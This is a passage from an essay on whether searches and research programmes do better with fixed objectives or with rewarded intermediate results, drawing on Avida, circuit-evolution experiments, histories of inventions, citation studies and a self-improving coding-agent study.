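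An organism could earn extra energy by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever they agree. Given 1100 and 1010, for instance, it returns 1001. The organisms' only logical instruction was NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NAND steps in the right arrangement, along with instructions that move the strings into place.

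Harder operations earned larger rewards, and the rewards multiplied together. The two easiest operations each doubled an organism's energy, so performing both quadrupled it. EQU multiplied its energy by 32. Lenski and colleagues then varied which operations earned a reward.

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
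| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The middle row covers 36 settings, one for each operation or pair of operations that could be left out, with ten populations per setting. At least one population evolved EQU in every setting. The success rate fell from 46 to 34 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, even though these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million when every operation earned one).

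The organisms evolved EQU partly by reusing instructions that served simpler operations. Lenski and colleagues found that the first organism to perform EQU in one population needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and that 22 of those also served simpler operations. In each of the 23 successful populations, the parent of the first organism with EQU could already perform at least four of the eight simpler operations. But no single one of the eight was necessary, since each was missing from at least one of these parents.

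Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, 111 mutational steps led to EQU. Of these, 45 improved the organism's fitness, 48 made no difference to it and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had that version of the program. The next mutation produced EQU, which disappeared when Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those five it was necessary for EQU.

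A program that kept only the fittest organisms would have discarded those three. In Avida, a less fit organism copies itself more slowly but may still have time to leave descendants before a neighbour's offspring replaces it. Fitness was therefore a useful guide over the 111 steps as a whole but a bad one at step 110. Selection that let less fit organisms reproduce could cope with that drop, which lasted for one mutation. We can learn less from this experiment about routes on which the score falls for a long time, as it did in the example of the robot and the wall.

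In the setting that produced the 0 of 50 result, organisms received no reward for getting closer to EQU. An answer with 31 of its 32 digits right received the same reward as no answer at all. The search failed because it had no score for closeness to guide it, and so there was also no such score to mislead it. The result therefore doesn't prove that a search fails when it pursues a single goal. Lenski and colleagues did not test a reward that grew as an organism's answer came closer to EQU, which would have been the nearest equivalent to the picture experiment.

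### Circuits built out of earlier circuits

The program in Arthur and Polak's *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004) did give credit for coming close to a goal. It also began with NAND, this time as an electronic circuit. At each step it wired a few existing circuits (at most 12) together at random and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal. If the new circuit met a need better than any existing one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it and could use it as a component in later circuits.

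Within 250,000 steps this produced circuits that could add two four-digit binary numbers or check whether two such numbers were equal. A narrower list of needs led to an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers, within 64,000 steps. Blind luck could not have produced the adder, which has 16 inputs and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible input combinations. For each combination, a circuit could give any of 2⁹ = 512 outputs. That makes 512^65,536 possible functions, a number with more than 177,000 digits, and only one of them adds correctly.

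The program managed it by way of the full adder, a circuit that adds one column of a binary sum: two digits and whatever was carried from the column before. A chain of full adders can add numbers of any length. When Arthur and Polak removed only the full adder from the list of needs, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. They don't give the number of runs behind this result, so it is weaker evidence than Lenski and colleagues' 0 of 50, although it supports the same conclusion. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, a later account of the work, Arthur generalises that complex needs went unmet once he and Polak removed the intermediate ones.

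In the same experiment, a goal sometimes helped the search before the program had reached it, because closeness to the goal correctly identified a stepping stone. One circuit got two of the three output digits of a 2-bit adder right and the last one wrong. The program kept it because no other circuit came closer to a 2-bit adder, and later made a working one by attaching parts that corrected the last digit. Occasionally the program found the 2-bit adder before the full adder, because partial progress towards the full adder had already produced useful parts.

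This works when complicated goals are built by repeating simpler ones, as adders are. When Arthur and Polak replaced the complicated goals with functions chosen at random, the program often could not reach them from its standard intermediate steps. When they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size, results also got worse. Intermediate goals have to produce parts that later goals can use, not just be easier.

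### Rewarding intermediate results and having no objectives

Both experiments offer support for Stanley and Lehman's view. The organisms kept NAND because it was useful in its own right when it appeared, not because it resembled EQU. The program likewise kept the full adder because it was already useful, without having to predict that it would lead to an 8-bit adder. The doughnut on Picbreeder survived in much the same way, because someone liked it.

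But in both experiments, people had set the goals before the search began. The nine operations and the list of needs each had their own tests of success. Lenski and colleagues set the size of each reward by the number of NAND steps the operation required, and Arthur and Polak chose their narrow list because they knew how adders work. Lenski and colleagues expect some readers to complain that they stacked the deck by choosing a feature that could be built from useful simpler ones, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good reply about biology, but anyone who hopes to use the same method on an unsolved problem has to find out what the useful simpler features are.

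So the experiments support rewarding many intermediate results, which is different from having no objectives. Neither experiment included a version that rewarded novelty alone. If someone had run novelty search in Avida and described an organism's behaviour by the logical operations it could perform, the search would have relied on much the same list of operations as Lenski and colleagues' rewards did, and favoured much the same discoveries.

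The list of rewarded intermediate results needs to be more complete when fewer routes lead to the goal. Avida's organisms could build EQU from many different combinations of simpler operations, so leaving any one or two off the list did little harm. Leaving out the full adder stopped Arthur and Polak's program, because nearly every practical way of adding longer numbers involves adding one column at a time. On an unfamiliar problem, the person choosing the rewards won't know how many routes there are, which is a reason to make the list longer than seems necessary. POET avoids part of this difficulty by generating its own intermediate tasks.

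But a longer list slows the search. With the broad list of needs, some of Arthur and Polak's runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder, over ten times as long as the narrow list took to produce an 8-bit one. The broad list also gave the program a wider stock of circuits to build from. The narrow list is plainly better for a team that already knows which parts it needs, but a team that expects its goal to change, or doubts that it has identified the right intermediate steps, has more reason to accept a slower search in exchange for the extra circuits.

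## What the history of technology shows

Lenski and colleagues decided in advance which results would earn their digital organisms a reward. Customers, armies and scientific journals also reward inventors for intermediate results, but nobody chooses those results with a later invention in mind. For some inventions, historians know fairly well what the people at each step were trying to do.

### Vacuum tubes and the electronic computer

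A vacuum tube controls a current of electrons flowing through an empty glass bulb. Thomas Edison came across this current in the early 1880s, while trying to find out why his light bulbs blackened on the inside. He put a metal plate into a bulb and found that electricity flowed to it from the hot filament. Edison patented an electrical meter based on the effect and did little more with it.

In 1904 the British engineer John Ambrose Fleming needed a better detector of radio signals for the Marconi company. He remembered that the current in Edison's bulbs flowed in only one direction, and found that such a bulb could detect the signals. Lee de Forest, an American inventor who also wanted a detector, added a third electrode in 1906. A small voltage on this electrode controls a much larger current, so the tube can amplify, though de Forest did not fully understand how. The telephone company AT&T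 bought the rights because it wanted to carry speech across the continent, and by 1915 its engineers had improved the tube enough to do so.

Other people turned the tube into a switch. In 1918 William Eccles and Frank Jordan, who wanted a sensitive electrical trigger, wired two tubes together so that the pair stayed in one of two states until a pulse flipped it. In the early 1930s the Cambridge physicist Charles Wynn-Williams had to count alpha particles that arrived too fast for mechanical counters, so he built counters out of gas-filled tubes. People built computers from tubes only after this. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, built Colossus for British codebreakers in 1943. The US Army needed tables for aiming artillery, so a team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, which had about 18,000 tubes and was finished in 1945.

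The early steps fit Stanley and Lehman's account well, since Fleming and de Forest were not thinking about computers. But they, like nearly everyone on this route, had a definite goal that looked achievable, and weren't just following their curiosity. The last steps also look much more like a computer than the first ones do, because a circuit that holds one of two states, or counts in twos, is a component of one. Flowers and the ENIAC team turned to tubes because they wanted something that switched faster than a mechanical relay.

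### Heat-resistant bacteria and the copying of DNA

The second route did start with curiosity. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock wanted to know how microbes live in nature and how hot water can get before nothing grows in it. In 1966 he and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, grew a new bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. They named it *Thermus aquaticus* and gave samples to a public collection. In 1976 Alice Chien, David Edgar and John Trela purified the enzyme that copies the bacterium's DNA, to compare it with the same enzyme in ordinary bacteria. The enzyme worked best at about 80°C.

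In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the biotechnology company Cetus, was looking for a way to read a single letter of a person's DNA. He instead thought of a method, now called the polymerase chain reaction, for copying any chosen stretch of DNA. Heating the DNA to about 95°C separates its two strands. When it cools, short pieces of DNA attach at the two ends of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme fills in the rest. Each round can double the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one copy into about a billion (2³⁰).

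Cetus first ran PCR with an enzyme from a gut bacterium. The heat in each round destroyed the enzyme, so someone had to add more every time. The company's scientists looked for an enzyme that could survive the heat, found one from *Thermus aquaticus* in the published literature, and had it working in 1986.

Brock could not have planned for this, and a funder who wanted better genetic tests would hardly have sent anyone to a hot spring. But Cetus found the enzyme by working backward from its goal. The method also worked before Cetus had the enzyme, though it was tedious, and other heat-loving microbes have since supplied alternatives. Without Brock's trip, Cetus would probably still have got a convenient method, but later.

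### Graphics chips and deep learning

In the 1990s Nvidia and its competitors wanted to sell cards that made computer games look better. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic for huge numbers of points, so their chips did many such calculations at once. Around 2001 the manufacturers made the chips programmable so game designers could write their own lighting effects.

Scientists soon noticed that they could do fast arithmetic on these chips by writing their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. Ian Buck, a student at Stanford, wrote a programming language that made this workaround unnecessary, and then joined Nvidia. In 2007 the company released CUDA, a set of tools for general calculation, hoping to sell chips to people who simulated molecules or searched for oil. Neural-network researchers had already begun to experiment with graphics chips, because training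 a network also consists largely of multiplying and adding many numbers at once. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest trained for less than a week on two gaming cards.

Video games and neural networks that name objects seem unrelated, but they use much the same arithmetic. The researchers who adopted gaming chips recognised the similarity because they knew what was slowing their work down. People outside the field could easily have missed it, and a gaming card would have scored zero on a test of how well products recognise photographs.

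### The transistor, which Bell Labs wanted

Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, set out to replace vacuum tubes, which burned out and used a lot of power. In 1936 its director of research, Mervin Kelly, told the newly hired physicist William Shockley that he hoped to see telephone exchanges switch calls electronically instead of with mechanical relays. In 1939 Shockley sketched an amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material that conducts better than glass but worse than metal. After World War II, Kelly set up a group to study solids.

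Shockley expected an electric field to change how well a thin semiconductor layer conducted, but the effect was far too weak. In 1946 John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside from the field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain spent more than a year studying surfaces to get around the problem. In December 1947 they pressed two closely spaced gold contacts onto a piece of germanium. The device amplified, but by a different mechanism from the one in Shockley's design.

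The goal had stayed the same for 11 years while the approach changed, partly because the group studied a failure instead of discarding it. The group also built on earlier work. Physicists in the 1920s and 1930s had worked out how electrons move through solids to understand why some materials conduct, and wartime radar engineers had learned to purify germanium and silicon.

In 1965 AT&T opened a large telephone exchange controlled by transistors, the kind of use Kelly had wanted the transistor for. If the electronic exchange counts as a major invention, this contradicts Stanley and Lehman's sweeping statement that nobody invented a prerequisite of a major invention with that invention in mind. It does not refute their claim about what usually happens. Kelly was not working towards the home computer, so in the history of that machine, the transistor is another result that people produced for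 a different purpose.

### What anecdotes leave out

Writers tell the story of the hot spring because it is surprising. They rarely write about a firm that wanted a stronger glue and developed one by studying glue. So we can't use a collection of striking cases to estimate how common such cases are.

The stories also omit the work that led nowhere. A funder needs to know how often work that looks unrelated to a goal turns out to help it, but the stories only show how often the work that helped had looked unrelated. Suppose there are 10,000 results, of which 9,000 look unrelated to some goal and 1,000 look related, and that 30 of them turn out to be needed, 18 that looked unrelated and 12 that looked related. Most of the stepping stones, 60 per cent, looked unrelated, but the chance of being needed was 1.2 per cent for a result that looked related and only 0.2 per cent for one that didn't.

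In this example the resemblance claim is true, but resemblance to the goal is still a useful guide to where to look first. A funder who relied on it completely would miss 18 of the 30 stepping stones, so the example also supports funding some work that looks irrelevant. These figures are invented. The real ones might support either side, and collecting more stories would not tell us what they are.

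How far back a history goes also affects whether an invention looks planned. If every invention depends directly on three earlier ones, each has 3⁵, or 243, ancestors five steps back (fewer if some appear twice). Some of them will almost certainly come from work unrelated to the final invention. A writer can make the computer look like a product of unrelated work by starting with Edison's blackened bulbs, or like a planned invention by starting with the Army's order for ENIAC.

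### Weapons and video recorders

Several groups have tried to use counts instead of anecdotes. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its spending on research had paid off. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers studied the history of 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for technology in each system that its predecessor had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams ignored anything from before 1945 and had about three months for each system.

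They documented 710 events and thought a fuller search would find two to three times as many. They classified 9 per cent of the events as science and 91 per cent as technology. Only 0.3 per cent, about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. In 61 per cent of cases, the people involved were trying to meet the requirement of a specific system.

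The developers of the Lance missile were assured before they began that the necessary knowledge already existed, but about 41 per cent of the missile's events happened after development had started. Developers of at least two other systems received the same false assurance. The Lance engineers' list of what was missing was too short, but they still finished the missile, so having the goal presumably helped them discover what else they needed.

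The teams also looked closely at a sample of important scientific events that came from researchers who were not then recognised experts. In each case the researcher's peers had disagreed about the merit of the approach, and the researcher had moved away and found other funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of money. Stanley would agree, but the teams traced only results used in weapons, so their sample excluded researchers who moved away and failed.

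Scientists attacked the study. Even federal officials doubted that it had much direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general, according to *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a contemporary report from the American Institute of Physics. The study's final report similarly concedes that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids. That theory dates from before 1945, so it could not appear among the study's 710 events.

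The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored a rival study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules so that chemists can study them). It went back as far as the 1850s, instead of stopping at 20 years or so. About 70 per cent of the 341 key events were "non-mission research", done for the sake of knowledge. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

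Each sponsor got an answer that suited it, but this doesn't imply dishonesty, because the starting date alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose experts trace 20 events behind an innovation of 1962. Fourteen are undirected research, 12 of them from before 1945, and six are directed research, one of them from before 1945. Undirected research makes up 70 per cent of all the events (14 of 20), but only 29 per cent of those from 1945 onwards (two of seven).

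The two studies also examined different technologies, and weapons may draw less on recent science than electron microscopes do. Neither study weighted its events by importance, so a discovery as important as the transistor counted the same as a slightly better fuse.

### Heart surgery and premature babies

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, objected to politicians applying the lessons of Hindsight to medicine, and published their own count in 1976. Most of what follows about their method comes from *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), which tried to repeat the count.

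Comroe and Dripps asked physicians to name the ten most important advances in treating the heart and lungs over the previous 30 years, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of 144 consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had needed. They examined about 4,000 articles, with no limit on how old an article could be, and picked 529 as essential. Of these, 41 per cent had no clinical aim, and 62 per cent reported basic research.

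People who wanted more money for basic science often quoted the finding that 62 per cent of the essential work was basic. But Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason for wanting to know. Research could therefore be both basic and clinically oriented, as a quarter of the entries in their table were. People with a clinical interest did 59 per cent of the essential work, though Comroe and Dripps counted even a brief mention of disease as an interest, unless it came in the speculation at the end of an article. The share with no clinical aim ranged from 16 per cent for preventing polio to 56 per cent for new diagnostic methods.

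Grant and colleagues chose the care of newborn babies as their field and soon had trouble deciding what counted as "essential". Doctors had known for years that giving steroids to a mother before a premature birth helps the baby's lungs, but most adopted the treatment only after statisticians combined the results of several trials. The statistical method was therefore essential too, but if Grant's team included it, they could see no natural place to stop. If they applied the word strictly, every advance followed the same generic path from discovery through animal tests to human trials. They concluded that nobody could repeat the original study as Comroe and Dripps had reported it.

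So they used citations instead. For each of five advances, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, took the 5 per cent of works those papers cited most, and repeated the step on those works until they had four generations. They then classified the papers by journal, so everything in *Nature*, for example, counted as basic. They reported that 2 to 21 per cent of the papers in the oldest generation, which was typically about 17 years older than the newest, were basic.

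This doesn't refute Comroe and Dripps. Between 34 and 55 per cent of the papers in that generation were in journals with no classification, and Grant and colleagues included them in the total. Without them, the basic share ranges from 3 per cent for ultrasound to 39 per cent for replacement surfactant, a substance that stops premature babies' lungs collapsing. For steroids and surfactant, the basic share rose with each older generation of papers, and was roughly double or more in the oldest compared with the newest, so a fifth generation might have raised it again. Grant later wrote that the journal measure was "too crude", according to *In defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010), an article from Speaking of Research, a group that campaigns for animal research.

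The report's best example of a stepping stone runs counter to its numerical results. In 1969 Graham Liggins was studying what starts labour in sheep. Some lambs that had received steroids were born so early that they should not have been able to breathe, yet their lungs filled with air. Grant and colleagues write that nobody could have predicted at the time that this work would benefit human babies.

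### One experiment, several labels

The four counts differ in how far back they go and in what they set against directed work.

| Study | How far back | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 1945 | Science with no assigned problem | 0.3% |
| TRACES | The 1850s | Research for the sake of knowledge | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | No limit | Research into mechanisms | 62% |
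| Comroe and Dripps | No limit | Research with no clinical aim | 41% |
| Grant and colleagues | Four generations of citations | Papers in basic journals | 2–21% |

Whether Bardeen and Brattain's work on semiconductor surfaces counts as directed or basic research depends on the rule in the third column. Hindsight's rule would make it directed, because Bell Labs wanted an amplifier. Comroe and Dripps's rule would make it basic, because Bardeen and Brattain were trying to find out why an electric field had so little effect. Sorting papers by journal would also make it basic, because they announced the transistor in *Physical Review*, a physics journal. A historian applying the rule from TRACES would have to decide whether Kelly's purpose or Bardeen's curiosity mattered more.

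None of these categories quite fits the dispute over objectives, which is about whether people were aiming at the later result. Those who were not may have had no practical aim, like Brock, or a different one, like Fleming. Fleming's work on radio was thoroughly directed, but it was still a stepping stone to the computer, which he had no thought of. Dividing research into directed and undirected therefore hides the most common kind of stepping stone on the routes to the computer and to deep learning, which is work directed at something else. Hindsight's data suggest that such work is common, since over 80 per cent of its events were used in more than one weapon system.

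### Links between patents and papers

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided these labels in "The Dual Frontier" (*Science*, 2017) by measuring the shortest chains of citations linking 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. A paper that a patent cites is one step from technology. If no patent cites a paper but a one-step paper does, it is two steps away, and so on. Among papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent led forward to a patent, and 61 per cent of patents led back to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps.

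The study is far larger than the others, and nobody had to decide which work was essential. It covers papers that led to no patent as well as those that did. But chains of citations form easily. If ten later papers cite each paper, four steps lead to as many as 10,000 papers, and a single patent citing any of them creates a link. Researchers cite papers out of courtesy or to disagree with them, and lawyers and patent examiners add references to establish whether an invention is new. So the 80 per cent figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how much research contributes to patents. The chains also don't show what a paper's author was trying to do.

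### Misjudging inventions that already existed

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in "Uncertainty and Technological Change" (1996) that inventors often had little idea what their inventions could be used for, even after they had made them work.

Rosenberg's examples include Guglielmo Marconi, who expected radio to serve mainly where wires could not go, such as between ships and the shore, and did not foresee broadcasting. In 1877 Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first did not want to patent the laser because they saw no use for light in telephone systems, which now carry most long-distance traffic as laser light through glass fibres. Thomas Watson of IBM thought in the late 1940s that just one of the company's machines could handle all the world's important scientific calculations.

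He also explains why such mistakes are hard to avoid. New inventions tend to work badly at first, and people judge them by their early form. Many also need some other invention before they become useful. The laser dates from 1960, but nobody made glass fibre clear enough for long-distance telephone calls until about 1970. To see the laser's value for telephone calls, the Bell lawyers would have had to foresee the fibre as well as understand the laser.

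These stories share the others' weakness, because Rosenberg picked memorable mistakes and doesn't count correct predictions. Marconi was right about ships, and Kelly was right that exchanges would one day switch calls electronically. Still, Rosenberg's cases are relevant to the claim about foresight because they concern what informed people believed at the time. Those people already had the invention to examine, while someone judging a half-finished result on the way to an unknown invention has less evidence.

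### What a better count would need

To measure how often a kind of research leads to useful inventions, a study has to start with the research and follow it forward, because a count that starts with successful inventions leaves out the research that failed. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a small study of this kind, covering 101 articles from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983 in which researchers promised a major medical use. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomised trials, and 19 had produced at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. Few of the technologies reached use, even though the researchers had an application in mind. The result would be more informative alongside a sample of articles from the same journals that made no such promise.

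Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) had such a comparison in their data on 365,380 research grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health made between 1980 and 2007. Private companies' patents cited research from 31 per cent of the grants. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), about 35 per cent of grants aimed at a particular disease led to patents, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. This five-point advantage is much smaller than Project Hindsight would lead one to expect, and it suggests that aiming at a disease does not ruin research or greatly improve it. But a patent's citation is weak evidence of a contribution, and many grants in the sample had little time to produce one. We also do not know whether a disease-oriented grant helped with its own disease or with something else.

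A better study would therefore have people who don't know which grants succeeded sort them by what the researchers wrote in their applications. It would separate three kinds of success: reaching the stated goal, helping with someone else's goal, and finding a use for work that had no practical goal. It would also compare what each kind of success cost, and follow the work for 30 years or more, because the undirected research in TRACES came so early.

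Tracing that many grants used to be impractical. Comroe and Dripps needed well over a hundred consultants to trace ten advances, whereas *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* describes a study in which one researcher did most of the tracing with linked databases. But databases cannot show what would have happened without a given result. To estimate that, someone would have to ask specialists about a sample of the links, including what else was available at the time and how long a substitute would have taken. A substitute for Brock's bacterium might have taken a few years.

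## Whether anyone can tell in advance which results will matter

Judging the value of Brock's bacterium in 1970 would have required knowing about a method that Mullis thought of in 1983. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can have that kind of knowledge in advance.

### What Popper ruled out

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because new knowledge changes history and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He thought the same limit applied to a machine predicting its own future results, because it could complete the prediction only after it had the results.

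Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it.

The argument matters for stepping stones because the value of a result often depends on later discoveries. But it leaves a good deal open. People can guess what they do not yet know, as Riemann did in 1859 when he stated his hypothesis without being able to prove it. They can also bet on a direction without knowing what they will find there. Suppose that 8 of the last 100 projects on heat-loving microbes led to a useful laboratory method, compared with 2 of the last 100 on some other group of microbes. A funder who wants laboratory methods has a reason to prefer the first group, and doesn't have to describe a single future method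 to say so. (These figures are invented.)

Popper's argument rules out forecasting discoveries in detail, but people might still be able to rank unfinished work better than chance. Whether they can depends on how the value of a result changes over time and how much of that change can be foreseen.

### Why the least useful ingredient can become the most useful

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of innovation in which inventors collect components, such as ingredients or programming tools, and a fixed recipe book determines which combinations make a product. A component's usefulness is the number of products containing it that the inventor can currently make.

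Suppose the recipe book has six entries: boiled egg (egg), toast (bread), pancakes (flour, egg, milk), white sauce (flour, butter, milk), shortbread (flour, butter, sugar) and cake (flour, egg, butter, sugar). A cook starts with egg, bread and flour, then buys milk, butter and sugar in that order.

| Ingredients in the kitchen | Usefulness of egg | Usefulness of bread | Usefulness of flour |
|---|---|---|---|
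| Egg, bread, flour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same and milk | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The same and butter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The same and sugar | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Flour goes from being the least useful ingredient to the most useful, although the flour hasn't changed. A cook who could keep only two ingredients at the start, and chose the two that made the most dishes, would have thrown the flour out.

The ranking changes because complicated products need more of the other components. Take a recipe that contains cocoa and two other ingredients. A cook who owns cocoa and a random third of everything else has roughly a one in three chance of owning each of the other two, so about one in nine of owning both. If the cook then buys all the rest, the number of such recipes within reach grows about ninefold. For recipes with s ingredients, the general rule is

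u(n′, s) ≈ u(n, s) × (n′/n)^(s − 1)

where u(n, s) is the average number of makeable recipes of that size that contain the ingredient when the cook owns n ingredients, and n′ is the number the cook will own later.

Fink and colleagues tested the rule on 56,498 real recipes with 381 possible ingredients. With only 127 of the ingredients, a cook can make 89 recipes that contain cocoa and 43 that contain cayenne pepper. To forecast the numbers for all 381 ingredients, three times as many, one groups these recipes by number of ingredients and multiplies the count in each group by the matching power of three.

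| Ingredients in the recipe | Multiply by | Cayenne recipes now | Cayenne forecast | Cocoa recipes now | Cocoa forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 22 | 66 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 162 | 37 | 333 |
| 4 | 27 | 12 | 324 | 16 | 432 |
| 5 | 81 | 8 | 648 | 8 | 648 |
| 6 | 243 | 1 | 243 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2,187 | 1 | 2,187 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 3,569 | 89 | 1,485 |

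The full kitchen has 7,950 recipes with cayenne and 4,801 with cocoa. The forecast ranks the two ingredients correctly using information from the small kitchen, even though cocoa was twice as useful as cayenne there. Both forecast numbers are less than half the true ones.

The cook's prediction was also only narrowly correct. One eight-ingredient recipe contributes 2,187 of the 3,569 predicted cayenne recipes. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would be 1,382, just below cocoa's, and the cook would have predicted the wrong order.

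In this model, a component's later usefulness can be foreseen only if the component already appears in a few products and those products are a fair sample of later ones. Flour in the first kitchen fails this test because the cook can't yet make any recipe that uses it, so its forecast usefulness is zero however large the kitchen becomes. Someone who had seen other people's cakes could make a better forecast, but only by using knowledge from outside the kitchen. The model also has a fixed recipe book and counts all products equally, whereas in research people are still writing the recipes and some products matter far more than others.

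How much there is to foresee varies by field. Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79,258 English words, whose components are letters, and with 1,158 software products, whose components are the 993 tools used to make them. The most useful letters stay nearly the same however many letters one has. Software tools often overtake one another in usefulness, and recipe ingredients fall in between. Fink and colleagues also compared a short-sighted strategy, which always acquires the component that is most useful now, with one that acquires the component that will be most useful at the end. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy was ahead by a factor of two early on and behind by a factor of two later. For software, it started ahead by a factor of ten but ended up behind.

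They suggest that serendipity is often an unforeseen rise in a component's usefulness. When one component rises in the ranking, another falls, so a search that keeps only what is useful today will keep some components that soon matter less. Following what is interesting, as Lehman and Stanley advise, might lead a searcher to keep the flour, but a more specific hint from the model is to check whether a component tends to appear in complicated products.

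### Papers that nobody cited for decades

Researchers can check such forecasts for scientific papers by counting later citations. "Data-driven predictions in the science of science" (*Science*, 2017), by Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra, reviewed what researchers had learned from citation records. Once a paper is a few years old, its later citations follow a fairly regular pattern. Papers that already have many citations attract more, and interest fades with age. The early count can therefore often be used to make a decent estimate of the later one.

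This forecasts later popularity from early popularity, so it can start only after other scientists have reacted. Forecasts made earlier do worse. Sinatra and other colleagues had found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of that scientist's papers. If someone publishes 50 papers, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the most cited. A funder who waits for a researcher's best work may already have missed it, or may have to wait for another 30 papers.

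Clauset and colleagues also placed major discoveries on a scale from expected to unexpected. Physicists expected to detect gravitational waves, because Einstein's theory predicted them. Antibiotics and the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe came as surprises. Evidently, people with a good theory can know what to look for, and then the main uncertainty is whether and when they will find it.

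Some papers don't follow the usual citation pattern. Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara, Filippo Radicchi and Alessandro Flammini searched more than 22 million papers for them in "Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" (*PNAS*, 2015). They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year between, they measured how far the paper fell below the line, divided that by the year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years lies on its line and scores 0. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 falls short by 2, 4 and 6 in the middle years, so it scores 12.

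A 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on a way to make graphite oxide had one of the highest scores. It attracted wide attention only around 2007, after another discovery had made the method more useful. Physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and chemists could use graphite oxide to make similar material in bulk. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data attracted wide attention only about a century later, when researchers in many fields had large datasets and computers.

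Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between such sleepers and ordinary papers, as scores ranged continuously from slight delays to extreme ones. Many of the sleepers eventually became important in a different discipline. So a committee that ranked papers by their first five years of citations would make some serious mistakes, and specialists in the paper's own field may be poorly placed to correct them. But the study did not test how well a careful reader could have done. Nobody asked chemists in 1958 to rank Hummers and Offeman's paper against others of that year. Citations also measure attention, and a result can be a necessary step without being cited.

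### Coding agents whose descendants did better than they did

In a computer search we can compare a candidate's score with what its descendants went on to achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, did this with coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. These agents can also edit their own code. Each edit produces a child, the child can produce children of its own, and the search grows a family tree. (The name refers partly to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help.)

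Two earlier systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), chose which agents to build on largely by their scores on programming tests. Wang and colleagues proposed pooling an agent's test results with those of all its descendants and judging the agent by the share of tests passed.

One agent can score higher than another even though its line, meaning the agent and its children, scores lower. Suppose agent P passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5, so its line passes 15 of 30, or 50 per cent. Agent Q passes only 4, but its two children pass 7 each, so its line passes 18 of 30, or 60 per cent.

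To see which measure was the better guide, they found the highest score that any descendant of each agent reached in the finished trees. They then calculated how closely each system's measure correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. In the weighted columns, estimates based on more tests count for more.

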